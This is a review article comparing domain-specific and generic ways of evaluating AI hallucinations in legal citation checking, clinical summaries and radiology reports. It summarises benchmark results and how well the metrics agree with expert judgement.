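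Phala, a company that publicised the LegalCiteBench benchmark, reports much worse results on a harder task. Models had to supply the exact citation for a case from a real American opinion, without searching for it, and the best scored 6.80 out of 100. The two findings are compatible because a model drafting an objection can choose cases it remembers, while LegalCiteBench requires one particular case.

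### Detecting errors in briefs

LePhantomCite has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and half of those contain planted errors. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a court decided, taken from the data for *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024).

Those 300 statements are a test of whether consistent answers are true. The original labels recorded only whether a model's two answers about a case agreed, and by that standard 115 statements were free of hallucination. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 in Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent statements were wrong.

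Some of the planted errors may be too easy. The team created non-existent citations by using made-up series of law reports, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", but a model that invents a case can just as well put it in a real series. For misquotations, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". These changes test quotation strictly but leave the meaning intact.

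The team tested five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model worked as an agent, with up to 30 steps in which to search CourtListener and the web and to read decisions. These are the shares of errors that each model found:

| Category | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 83.9% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 49.1% |
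| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 50.9% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 45.8% |
| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 66.9% | 55.1% | 65.0% | 41.1% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 16.9% | 21.1% | 28.9% | 12.0% |

In the table, wrong page references were the hardest category for four of the five models, usually by a wide margin. The fifth, Qwen3.6-27B, did only slightly worse on misrepresented content than on page references. These results contradict the paper's conclusion, where Liu and colleagues write that misrepresented content was the hardest category for every system. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that models did worst on page references.

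But the figure for page references is shaky. The percentages imply that the test contained 53 wrong pages, of which GPT-5 found 28. In the paper's May 2026 version, Liu and colleagues had reported 18.2% for GPT-5 on page references and 82.6% on misquotations.

GPT-5's recall was 58.2% without tools and 84.4% with them. With tools, it found 265 of the 314 errors and missed 49, including 18 because it ran out of steps before checking the citation.

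GPT-5's precision of 40.8% means that it also raised about 385 false alarms, roughly one per excerpt. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong. The proportion would probably be lower in real use, so a larger share of GPT-5's flags would be false alarms. If 7% of citations were wrong and GPT-5 flagged correct and incorrect citations at the same rates as in LePhantomCite, about one flag in seven would mark a real error.

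Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the detection test, ran in Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, and reached 76.1% precision with 62.8% recall. It found about 68 fewer errors than GPT-5 but raised over 300 fewer false alarms. A court clerk with a stack of filings would probably prefer Opus 4.8, while a lawyer checking one important brief might accept the extra work of ruling out GPT-5's false alarms. Since the two models ran in different agents, it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the models themselves.

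### Missing records and false alarms

American court decisions are public, but no free database has all of them. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs were missing from CourtListener. Most of these used reference numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis, which CourtListener often can't match to a case.

The test included 132 such citations, all of them correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a failed search as proof that the case didn't exist. GPT-5 flagged 33 and Opus 4.8 flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the missing citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. For *Walters v. Benedict College*, for example, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number.

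Missing records also help explain the poor results on page references. The page numbers in law reports come from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Without page numbers, an agent can't determine whether a passage is on page 511 or page 514, even if it has the right decision.

But the gaps in CourtListener explain only a small part of GPT-5's false alarms, since 33 is less than a tenth of 385. When Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent mistakes, they found that it had correctly flagged more than ten slips by the original lawyers, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*, and they corrected the labels. They reviewed only GPT-5's flags, so another model that noticed a different slip would still lose marks for it.

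### Whether authority supports the advice

A citation can be accurate in every part and still mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, includes a hypothetical example. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the person asks whether they have 30 days to appeal.

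A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule exists, and it gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case. However, Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days if the federal government or one of its agencies is a party. The person therefore has until June 30, not May 31. Someone who believed the model and reconsidered appealing in mid-June would give up an appeal they could still file.

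If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer and citation would have been right. A judge model that compares the answer only with the cited rule will pass it in both cases. To catch the error, the judge needs the identities of the parties and the rule that the answer didn't cite.

Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose to judge a claim $c$, an authority $a$ and a legal context $k$ together. The context includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The authority warrants the claim if it

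- exists,
- supports the claim,
- applies in that context,
- is current on the relevant date, and
- has the legal status that the answer gives it.

This applies only to consequential claims, meaning those that could change what the user does, such as a specific deadline. A remark that deadlines vary usually doesn't count.

They list eight ways in which an answer can fail. Most of the examples here are theirs.

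| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | The answer cites a case that doesn't exist |
| Attribution | The answer cites a bankruptcy rule that sets a deadline as proof that a court has no power to hear a late appeal |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissenting opinion as binding law |
| Jurisdiction | The answer applies a California trial court's order to a housing dispute in British Columbia |
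| Temporality | The answer gives the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court has overruled it |
| Procedural posture | The answer explains how to appeal to someone whose trial hasn't finished |
| False-premise compliance | The user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, and the answer invents a reason, although she joined the majority |
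| Epistemic overreach | The answer gives a tenant 30 days to file a claim without knowing where the tenant lives |

LePhantomCite's categories fall almost entirely under existence and attribution. That is reasonable for a tool that checks citations in briefs, because the lawyer has already chosen the court and the stage of the case is known. A member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice may not mention the court or the stage.

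Annotators record simple facts, such as whether the source exists, which jurisdiction it belongs to and how well it supports the claim. The eight modes follow from these records, so annotators don't have to choose among them. For the appeal deadline, the support is partial because the rule covers ordinary cases but not this one. Annotators also record whether the answer should have stated the law, narrowed its claim, asked for more facts, given a warning, corrected the user or declined.

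To account for harm, Taranukhin and Shwartz give each claim a weight $w(c)$ and calculate

$$\frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,\mathbb{I}[c \text{ is unwarranted}]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

Suppose an answer has a wrong deadline and two correct background statements. With equal weights, the error rate is 33%. It rises to 71% if the deadline counts five times as much as each background statement, and to 83% if it counts ten times as much. Somebody has to choose these weights, as with the risk ratings for medical errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to fix the weights in advance and report how much the results change under other weights.

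### A pilot with 18 written answers

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on six questions, including the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs and the same appeal against a private company. For each question they wrote three answers by hand: one that applies a standard rule without qualification, one that refuses to help, and one that states the law the authority supports and its limits. The 18 answers contain 42 claim-authority pairs.

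The labels in the paper's appendix give these totals for whole answers:

| Test | Unqualified answers passed (of 6) | Refusals passed (of 6) | Qualified answers passed (of 6) | Total (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source exists | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Source is relevant | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Source supports the sentence | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Claim has full warrant | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Response is appropriate | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

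Every answer passes the existence and relevance tests, even though five of the six unqualified answers would mislead the user. The unqualified answer about the private company would not, because the standard rule applies there. The six refusals contain no unwarranted claims, but they all fail the last test because they withhold help that the model could safely give.

These totals show that the labels can disagree, so they measure different things. The totals don't measure how often real models make such errors, because no model wrote the answers. The authors picked questions on which the obvious rule was likely to mislead, and for each question they wrote one answer that applied that rule. They could have produced almost any failure rate by writing more answers of one kind.

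The pilot also provides weaker evidence about warrant than about existence. The same 13 answers fully pass both the sentence-support and full-warrant tests. Of the other five, three have partial support and two have none. An existing measure of citation support would miss the problem only if it counted partial support as a pass.

Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that their argument would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the results on real outputs. They suggest a first benchmark of 250 questions and estimate that it would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. Some of that work would recur, because experts would have to check the high-risk claims in every new system's answers.

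Another objection is that the law is often unclear. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* points out that many legal tasks, such as drafting a contract, may have no single accepted answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz would label such questions "unsettled" and penalise a model for presenting one side as settled law. A lawyer may still argue in a brief that a court should change the law, provided they present this as a proposed change and disclose the decisions against it.

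### Agents under Chinese law

In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed a much finer scheme with Chinese legal practitioners. It has 27 error types in two layers. The first layer contains 19 types of mistake about the law or the facts, such as citing Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. The second covers mistakes in how an agent works, such as misreading the date of a case as 2008 when the search tool returned 2018.

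The second layer helps developers because the same wrong answer can have different causes. An agent that cites the wrong article may have searched for the wrong thing, or it may have found the right article and misread it. Changing the search tool would fix only the first problem.

The benchmark has 3,414 questions. Even the best combination of model and agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ReAct method, made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the attempts that gave the right answer still contained an error about the law or the facts.

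Neither figure estimates how often legal agents fail in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept a fixed-answer question only if six other models had failed it on all four tries. A judge model also checked each attempt for many types of error, and it agreed with experts on 86.9% of a sample of its decisions. Even occasional mistakes by the judge add up over so many checks. If it wrongly flagged 5% of correct items and made 20 independent checks per attempt, it would report at least one error in 64% of flawless attempts.

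Wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal appeared in the same attempt 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the two have a common cause. That may be true, but the judge assessed both types with the same prompt, so it may have counted the same mistake twice.

### Claims about New York decisions

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests models without requiring them to find the source. Its benchmark, PARCEL, gives a model the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it, like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation. The model must classify the claim as supported by the decision, refuted by it, or neither. A language model wrote the 3,396 claims, using real briefs as examples of style.

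Six of the seven models reached at least 90% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%. Gemini 3 Flash had also picked out the examples from the briefs, which may have helped it. These scores are much higher than those on LePhantomCite, which suggests that finding the right text is a large part of the difficulty in checking citations. The comparison is rough, though, because the models and the errors were different.

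The models were better at noticing contradictions than at noticing missing support. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. The hardest claims brought in a precedent that the decision never mentioned. Average accuracy on these was 72%, lowered by one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 24%. The other six averaged 83%.

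Some of these errors may be disputes about whether an inference counts as support. One claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision names only the section of the traffic law that the defendant broke, which covers that offence. Most of the models accepted the claim, and Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the words aren't in the decision. A lawyer using Taranukhin and Shwartz's labels might reasonably call it inferential support. Demir and Canbaz don't report having lawyers check their labels, so it is hard to tell how many other cases are like this one.

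### Which distinctions carry over

Earlier researchers had separated some of these errors. According to Demir and Canbaz, Dahl and colleagues distinguished misreading the text a model is given from misstating the law outside that text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, extended that scheme to legal research tools that search before they answer. Such tools can cite a real source that doesn't support the answer.

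*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defined five types of factual error for questions about Chinese statutes. It also compared its automatic scores with the judgement of three lawyers. In 98% of cases, the scores matched the lawyers' majority view on whether a cited statute was accurate. For the truthfulness of legal claims in general, the correlation with the lawyers' judgement was only 0.62 to 0.71. This fits the pattern in LePhantomCite, where models found invented cases more reliably than misrepresented ones.

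Much of the vocabulary differs, but several of the schemes ask the same questions:

| Question | Liu and colleagues, US briefs | Taranukhin and Shwartz, mainly US law | Zhou and colleagues, Chinese law | Hu and colleagues, Chinese statutes | Demir and Canbaz, New York decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Non-existent citation | Existence | Source fabrication | Fabricated provision | – |
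| Does the reference lead to the right place? | Mismatched name, wrong page | Part of existence | Wrong paragraph or item | Wrong law name, wrong number | – |
| Does the source support the claim? | Misrepresented content | Attribution | Misapplied citation | Irrelevant provision, advice against the law | Refuted, not found |
| How much legal force does it have? | – | Authority status | Confused rank of sources | – | Majority and dissent swapped |
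| Does it apply to this case? | – | Jurisdiction, temporality, posture | Wrong court, wrong procedural step | – | – |
| Is a decisive exception missing? | – | – | Exception omission | – | – |

The five schemes have only one test in common, which is whether the source supports the claim. Every scheme that covers whole citations also tests whether the source exists. A team in another country could safely start with these two tests. Medical notes raise similar questions, since a scribe can invent a blood test or misreport a real one.

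The error categories depend on the legal system. American lawyers cite cases by volume and page, so a list of errors for American law needs categories for mismatched names and wrong pages. Chinese lawyers rely more on statutes, and the corresponding error is citing the right article but the wrong paragraph. Errors about legal force differ even more. In New York, a model can mistake a dissent for the court's decision, while in China it might treat a local regulation as overriding a national statute. Zhou and colleagues warn that their list may miss errors that occur only in systems based on precedent, such as treating a persuasive decision as binding.

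Some errors also fit different categories in different schemes. Zhou and colleagues classify it as a deadline error when a model gives China's general time limit for civil claims as two years instead of three. But two years was the rule until 2017, so the same mistake could count as outdated law in Taranukhin and Shwartz's scheme. A developer would want to know that the answer matches an old rule, because the fix might be to remove old statutes from the search index.

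Citations to nonexistent cases can occur in any country, but they can be easier to catch in some than in others. Canada's free national database, CanLII, covers all the country's courts and is generally complete for decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal remarked that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, the same check can require a paid subscription, which people without lawyers rarely have.

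## How generic scores compare with domain categories

To write categories like the legal ones, a team has to pay experts to read, label and argue over outputs. Using a ready-made score costs far less. Researchers have tested many such scores against human judgement, but only some of those tests help show whether domain categories do better.

### The dispute over ready-made scores

Husain and Shankar advise against measuring quality with ready-made metrics, such as the helpfulness or coherence scores that often come with evaluation software. A good score on these doesn't mean that the product works. Eleanor Berger, a teaching assistant on their course, said that at worst such scores create "an illusion of confidence that is unjustified". In an example from *AI Evals*, an assistant for estate agents offers viewings of homes that aren't available. A few lines of code could catch this error,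 which a similarity or verbosity score would miss.

Their one exception is that people who understand the limits of generic scores can use them to find outputs worth reading. They cite no experiment for this or for their advice on sample size.

One argument for shared scores is that they take less work than custom judges, which need labelled examples and regular maintenance. Husain and Shankar have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. A small team with a low-risk product may reasonably decide not to build custom judges.

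Shared scores also make comparison easier. If two hospitals each write their own codebook, they can't tell whose AI scribe is better, but if they compute the same score in the same way, they at least have comparable numbers. A fixed score is also easier to repeat the next year than annotators' judgements, because the annotators' criteria may have drifted.

In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) want to combine the benefits of generic scores and domain categories. They propose tests that developers can run privately as often as they like, with public questions, code and scores, and with experts involved from the start. Private runs matter because a team that can only test on a public leaderboard has a reason to keep submitting until it scores well by chance. Norman and colleagues cite a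 research team that made 200 submissions to an image recognition contest in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined.

A case study shows how a generic score can go wrong. A political consultant and a doctor answered 64 questions about American elections and medical diagnoses, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions. Software computed 12 metrics for every answer, including a total hallucination score. The consultant did better than the model on elections, but the doctor's answers on medicine looked considerably more hallucinated than the model's.

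This happened mainly because the doctor's answers had a higher density of factual claims (14.9 against 5.0). The doctor also cited no sources, and named medical school when asked what he would cite if he had to. Doctors don't usually cite sources when they talk to patients.

The study involved one doctor, an old model and some odd metrics. Four of the 12 metrics gave every answer zero because they measure features such as disclaimers that a text is fiction. So the result is a good warning against applying a score to text it doesn't suit, but weak evidence about better scores. Norman and colleagues don't test whether a benchmark built their way would avoid the problem.

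They acknowledge that experts can charge several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that expert knowledge stays useful until the law or the science changes. That is a good argument for sharing questions and reference answers, but it's weaker for open-ended answers, because someone has to judge the new answers each new model produces. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score.

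### Six types of score against human labels

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared six types of hallucination metric. They covered 37 models and four datasets of dialogues and questions, and checked the metrics against human labels on five subsets. These are the results for three of the metrics and for a combination of five:

| Test set | GPT-4 as judge | Critic, trained on dialogues | Consistency model | Combination |
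|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Begin, TC | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Begin, WoW | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. The first two columns use a different measure from the last two, so comparisons between them are only rough. Still, the GPT-4 judge is the only method that stays well above chance throughout, and the consistency model is no better than guessing on average. Critic does well on the three Begin sets, whose dialogues resemble its training data, but scores at chance on HaluEval, even on HaluEval's dialogues.

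A detector can also score well because of the mix of answers in the test. On two of the Begin sets, the consistency model and K-BertScore, a similarity measure, both labelled every answer a hallucination. Most of the answers were hallucinations, so both detectors were usually right without distinguishing hallucinations from other answers. Anyone testing a detector should therefore compare it with the rules "flag everything" and "flag nothing".

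Different metrics can support opposite conclusions about the same model. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. They scored poorly for this on K-BertScore, which rewards similarity to the source, but scored well on Critic and with the GPT-4 judge.

These results are a reason to choose a generic score carefully, and newer judges may well do better than GPT-4. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't test any domain categories, so their results can't settle the dispute.

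### Detectors that respond to different errors

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers. Some hallucination detectors look for patterns in these numbers instead of examining the text. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tests three of these detectors on different kinds of error.

If an answer has $m$ tokens and the rows of a matrix $H$ hold their representations, the hidden score is

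$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^\top)$$

Geometrically, it measures the volume that the representations span, which tends to be larger for hallucinations. Matrix entropy also measures spread. It divides each eigenvalue of $HH^\top$ by their total, then applies the same entropy formula that Farquhar and colleagues use for groups of answers. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

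Yeats and colleagues used simple questions with numerical answers, such as what 46 × 53 is, what year an event happened, or how often a word appears in a list. They made faulty answers by changing the number, answering a different question, cutting the answer short, or repeating it with conflicting numbers. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

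| Detector | Irrelevant | Cut short | Incoherent | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.81 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The hidden score is excellent at detecting irrelevant answers, but it almost always rates an incoherent answer as less suspicious than a correct one. If half of the faulty answers in a test were irrelevant and half were incoherent, the score's overall result would be close to 0.5, and a developer would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

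Matrix entropy may be detecting length more than incoherence. Its maximum value rises with the number of tokens, and Yeats and colleagues made answers incoherent by repeating them, which also made them longer. Sensitivity to length would also explain why matrix entropy does badly on answers that stop early.

How well the hidden score works also depends on the subject of the question. It reached 0.92 for wrong answers to multiplication problems, but only 0.57 when the test mixed all three subjects. Its typical value varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single cut-off worked for all of them. Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with copies that had the number changed by 1, 2 or 5. For the smallest errors, the result rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The method suits numbers, but it's much less clear which alternatives to compare with a phrase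 like "no suicidality".

These results come from artificial answers given to one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the exact figures won't apply to clinical notes. They are still good evidence that developers should test a detector on each kind of error separately.

### A high average for cancer summaries

Careology makes an app in which cancer patients record symptoms, medicines, weight, mood and other details between appointments. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarises these records for clinicians. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), who all work for Careology, had a Mistral model score 103 of the summaries for faithfulness. The average was 0.944 out of 1.

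Most of the summaries scored a perfect 1, and 23 scored less. For the average to be 0.944, those 23 must have averaged about 0.75. Ahmad and colleagues read all of them and found several recurring problems:

- The summary got the timing wrong, for example by describing a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it.
- It gave a wrong number, such as a weight of 93 kg that wasn't in the data.
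- It over-interpreted the records, for example by describing a symptom as improving or resolved without enough evidence.
- It broke an instruction, such as one to name the patient in every sentence.

The wrong weight and the wrong appointment status each scored 0.75. A reader couldn't tell from the average of 0.944 what these errors were, how serious they were, or that they need different fixes. The low completeness scores were even more misleading, because they came mainly from summaries that left out the patient's name after the first sentence. A clinician would care much less about that than about either error.

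The judge also seems to have made mistakes. In one example of a timing error, it flagged a summary for giving the date of an assessment as November 21st when the data had November 21st, 2025, which looks like the same date.

Ahmad and colleagues don't count the errors of each kind, and they are inconsistent about which was most common. They attribute most of the errors to subtle inaccuracies and unsupported inferences in one passage, but to failures to follow instructions in another. They also don't report a similar reading of the 80 summaries with perfect scores, so they can't say what the judge missed.

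Clinicians at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London found different kinds of problems. They gave mostly high ratings, but some complained about medication errors and outdated information. The model had never received the medication data that one reviewer expected, and the summaries didn't make clear which dates they covered. A summary can have both problems and still be faithful to the data the model received.

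### Head-to-head tests in radiology

Radiology offers the most direct comparison between generic and clinical scores. In several studies, radiologists compared draft reports with a reference report on the same scan and counted the errors. Researchers can then check which automatic scores rank the drafts in the same order as the error counts do.

The scores differ in how much they draw on radiology. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words they have in common. RadCliQ, from 2023, combines several automatic scores, including BLEU, in a formula fitted to radiologists' error counts. GREEN, from 2024, uses a language model to count errors. Its prompt, reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026), lists categories such as false findings, missing findings and wrong locations,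 and separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), one of two newer scores that use more detailed categories, weights each finding by its importance. An urgent finding counts as 1, a non-urgent one that needs action as 0.5, a minor one as 0.25 and an expected one as 0. The weight depends on the patient, so a calcified aorta counts as 0 in a 75-year-old but may count as 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

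*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list every finding in both reports and match those that describe the same thing. Fixed rules and the model then grade the differences on ten attributes, such as which side of the body is affected. The paper also compares this method with the others on four sets of reports.

The table gives Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of draft pairs that a score and the radiologists rank the same way, minus the share they rank oppositely. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The first column includes all errors, and the others include only significant ones.

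| Score | ReXVal, chest X-rays | RadEvalExpert, chest X-rays | RadPref, chest X-rays | MetricEval-BodyCT, CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

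Scores that count clinical errors do better than text-overlap scores on all four sets. On ReXVal, the oldest set, ROUGE-L is not much worse than GREEN, but the drafts there are real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored well on one of several automatic measures. On RadEvalExpert, where models wrote the drafts, text overlap is almost useless.

A clinical score may also fail outside the area it was made for. RadCliQ does no better than text overlap on CT scans, where reports are longer and contain more measurements. (RadMatch had a home advantage there, because Corbière and colleagues also built the CT set.)

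Part of the agreement in such tables may depend little on the drafts. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) includes a check that uses only a count taken from the reference report. On 100 pairs of reports, the count's correlation with the total number of errors was 0.47, higher than RadCliQ's 0.34, probably because a model has more to get wrong when a patient has more findings. For significant errors, the count's correlation was only 0.20, compared with 0.43 for GREEN.

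*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing drafts of the same report, using 208 reference reports with three drafts each. Across all drafts, GREEN's agreement with radiologists on significant errors was 0.18 and BLEU's was indistinguishable from zero. Among drafts of the same report, GREEN's was 0.20 and BLEU's was 0.15, although the two figures come from different subsets. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on these drafts also shrinks, from 0.27 to 0.10, when Corbière and colleagues compare only drafts of the same report. The advantage of clinical scores is therefore real but smaller than the table suggests.

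Results for single categories are even less consistent. None of the scores Xu and colleagues tested reliably tracked false findings. CheXbert, which labels reports with a fixed list of conditions, had an agreement of 0.50 on missing findings, compared with 0.25 for GREEN. Yet across all drafts, a higher CheXbert score was associated with a slightly higher total number of significant errors.

### Whether the categories cause the improvement

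RadMatch does better than older scores, but its categories may not be the reason. Corbière and colleagues also gave RadMatch's judge model, Gemma 4 31B, both reports and asked only for the number of significant errors. This did about as well as the full method, with an agreement of 0.81 against RadMatch's 0.79 on ReXVal, 0.56 against 0.52 on RadEvalExpert, and 0.42 against 0.45 on CT scans.

This is the best evidence that a team can rank outputs well without detailed categories. The question asked about clinical significance, so it wasn't completely generic, but nobody had to write a taxonomy. On CT scans, though, the model's answers matched the radiologists' count of all errors (0.66) much better than their count of significant ones (0.42), so the model was better at detecting errors than at identifying which ones mattered.

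How a score combines errors also affects how well it agrees with radiologists. On four groups of 50 drafts from ReXVal, CRIMSON's final score, which runs from just above −1 to 1, had an agreement of 0.61 to 0.71 with radiologists' counts of significant errors. A simple count of the errors GREEN detected reached 0.71 to 0.80, and CRIMSON's weighted error count reached 0.77 to 0.80. Counts may have an advantage here because the radiologists' assessments were also counts.

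Baharoon and colleagues report a much larger gap on 30 test cases. CRIMSON ranked the reports the same way as three radiologists in all 30 cases, GREEN in 10 and ROUGE-L in two. But they designed the cases around problems that CRIMSON was meant to solve, such as taking the patient's age into account, so the test demonstrates what CRIMSON can do more than it compares the metrics fairly.

The categories are more clearly useful for explaining a bad result. Corbière and colleagues found that most models for CT scans made more significant errors than a fixed report stating that everything was normal. From an overall score, the developers would have learned only that the reports were poor. The researchers' records show that the models did badly because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported. One model, Merlin, stated that the patient had had a hysterectomy in 84% of its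 reports on one dataset, and in 86% of cases where the reference report described a prostate.

*ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with ReXVal's error counts doesn't prove that a score is reliable, because ReXVal's radiologists recorded only the number of errors, without explaining them. A judge can also get the count right because its misses and false alarms cancel out, as Claude Opus 4.7's did on the peer reviews. Corbière and colleagues checked for this by asking radiologists to review RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. The radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but downgraded the severity of 25 of the 100 it had called significant.

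For the CT scans, radiologists recorded the category of each error, but Corbière and colleagues compared the number of errors in each category only with each method's single overall score. RadMatch's score had an agreement of 0.63 with the number of invented findings, but at most 0.08 with the number in any other category. The paper doesn't report whether RadMatch's own count for each category, such as missed findings, matches the radiologists' count, which a hospital would need to know if it wanted a separate rate for each kind of error.

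### Errors that expert criteria miss

Criteria written by experts can also create false confidence. For each question in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, doctors write a rubric, or list of criteria, and a language model checks each answer against it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether the scores fall when an answer contains a clinical error.

The original answers came from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model inserted one error into a copy of each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors came from a list of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, read a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

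Most often, the score didn't change. Farrow and colleagues summarise each benchmark by the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher, plus half the share of ties. If the original won 30% of the time, tied 60% and lost 10%, the result would be 0.60. The result for HealthBench was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's 11, was close to chance.

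Rubrics miss planted errors because they list what a good answer should contain, and the error often affects something that isn't on the list. For example, an answer that recommends paracetamol at a dangerous dose still meets a criterion that only requires it to recommend paracetamol. Reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could affect care, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least often. The original answer beat the version with the planted error most of the time for only three of the 13 error types.

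Specific criteria helped when they covered the right fact. In a separate test with known medical hallucinations, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest cases, the result fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. On HealthBench, criteria written for one question did better than criteria shared across questions (0.61 against 0.54).

When the 13 error types were added to the rubric as criteria, the grader caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the treatment errors. But the rubric then listed exactly what to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

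A general-purpose method caught many of the errors that the doctors' criteria had missed. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of answers with tied scores, split each answer into claims, and searched the web for evidence on each claim. This method flagged the planted error in about 78% of cases, but it also flagged something in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had independently checked the original answers, so some of those flags may have been correct.

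HealthBench's rubrics describe good answers, while a codebook is built from observed errors. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. But a codebook, too, can miss errors outside its categories. A judge looking for wrong relatives and narrowed risk assessments won't report an invented blood test. Domain categories and generic checks can therefore be more useful together than either is alone.

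### When to use each

A generic score is enough when a team needs only a rough ranking and a mistake would do little harm. The team might use one to narrow ten models down to three, or to notice that an update has made summaries much worse. It should first compare the score with an expert's labels on the same kind of text, and check that the score does better than flagging everything or nothing. If the team only needs a ranking, it can also try asking a strong model to count the serious errors, which in radiology worked about as well as a detailed taxonomy.

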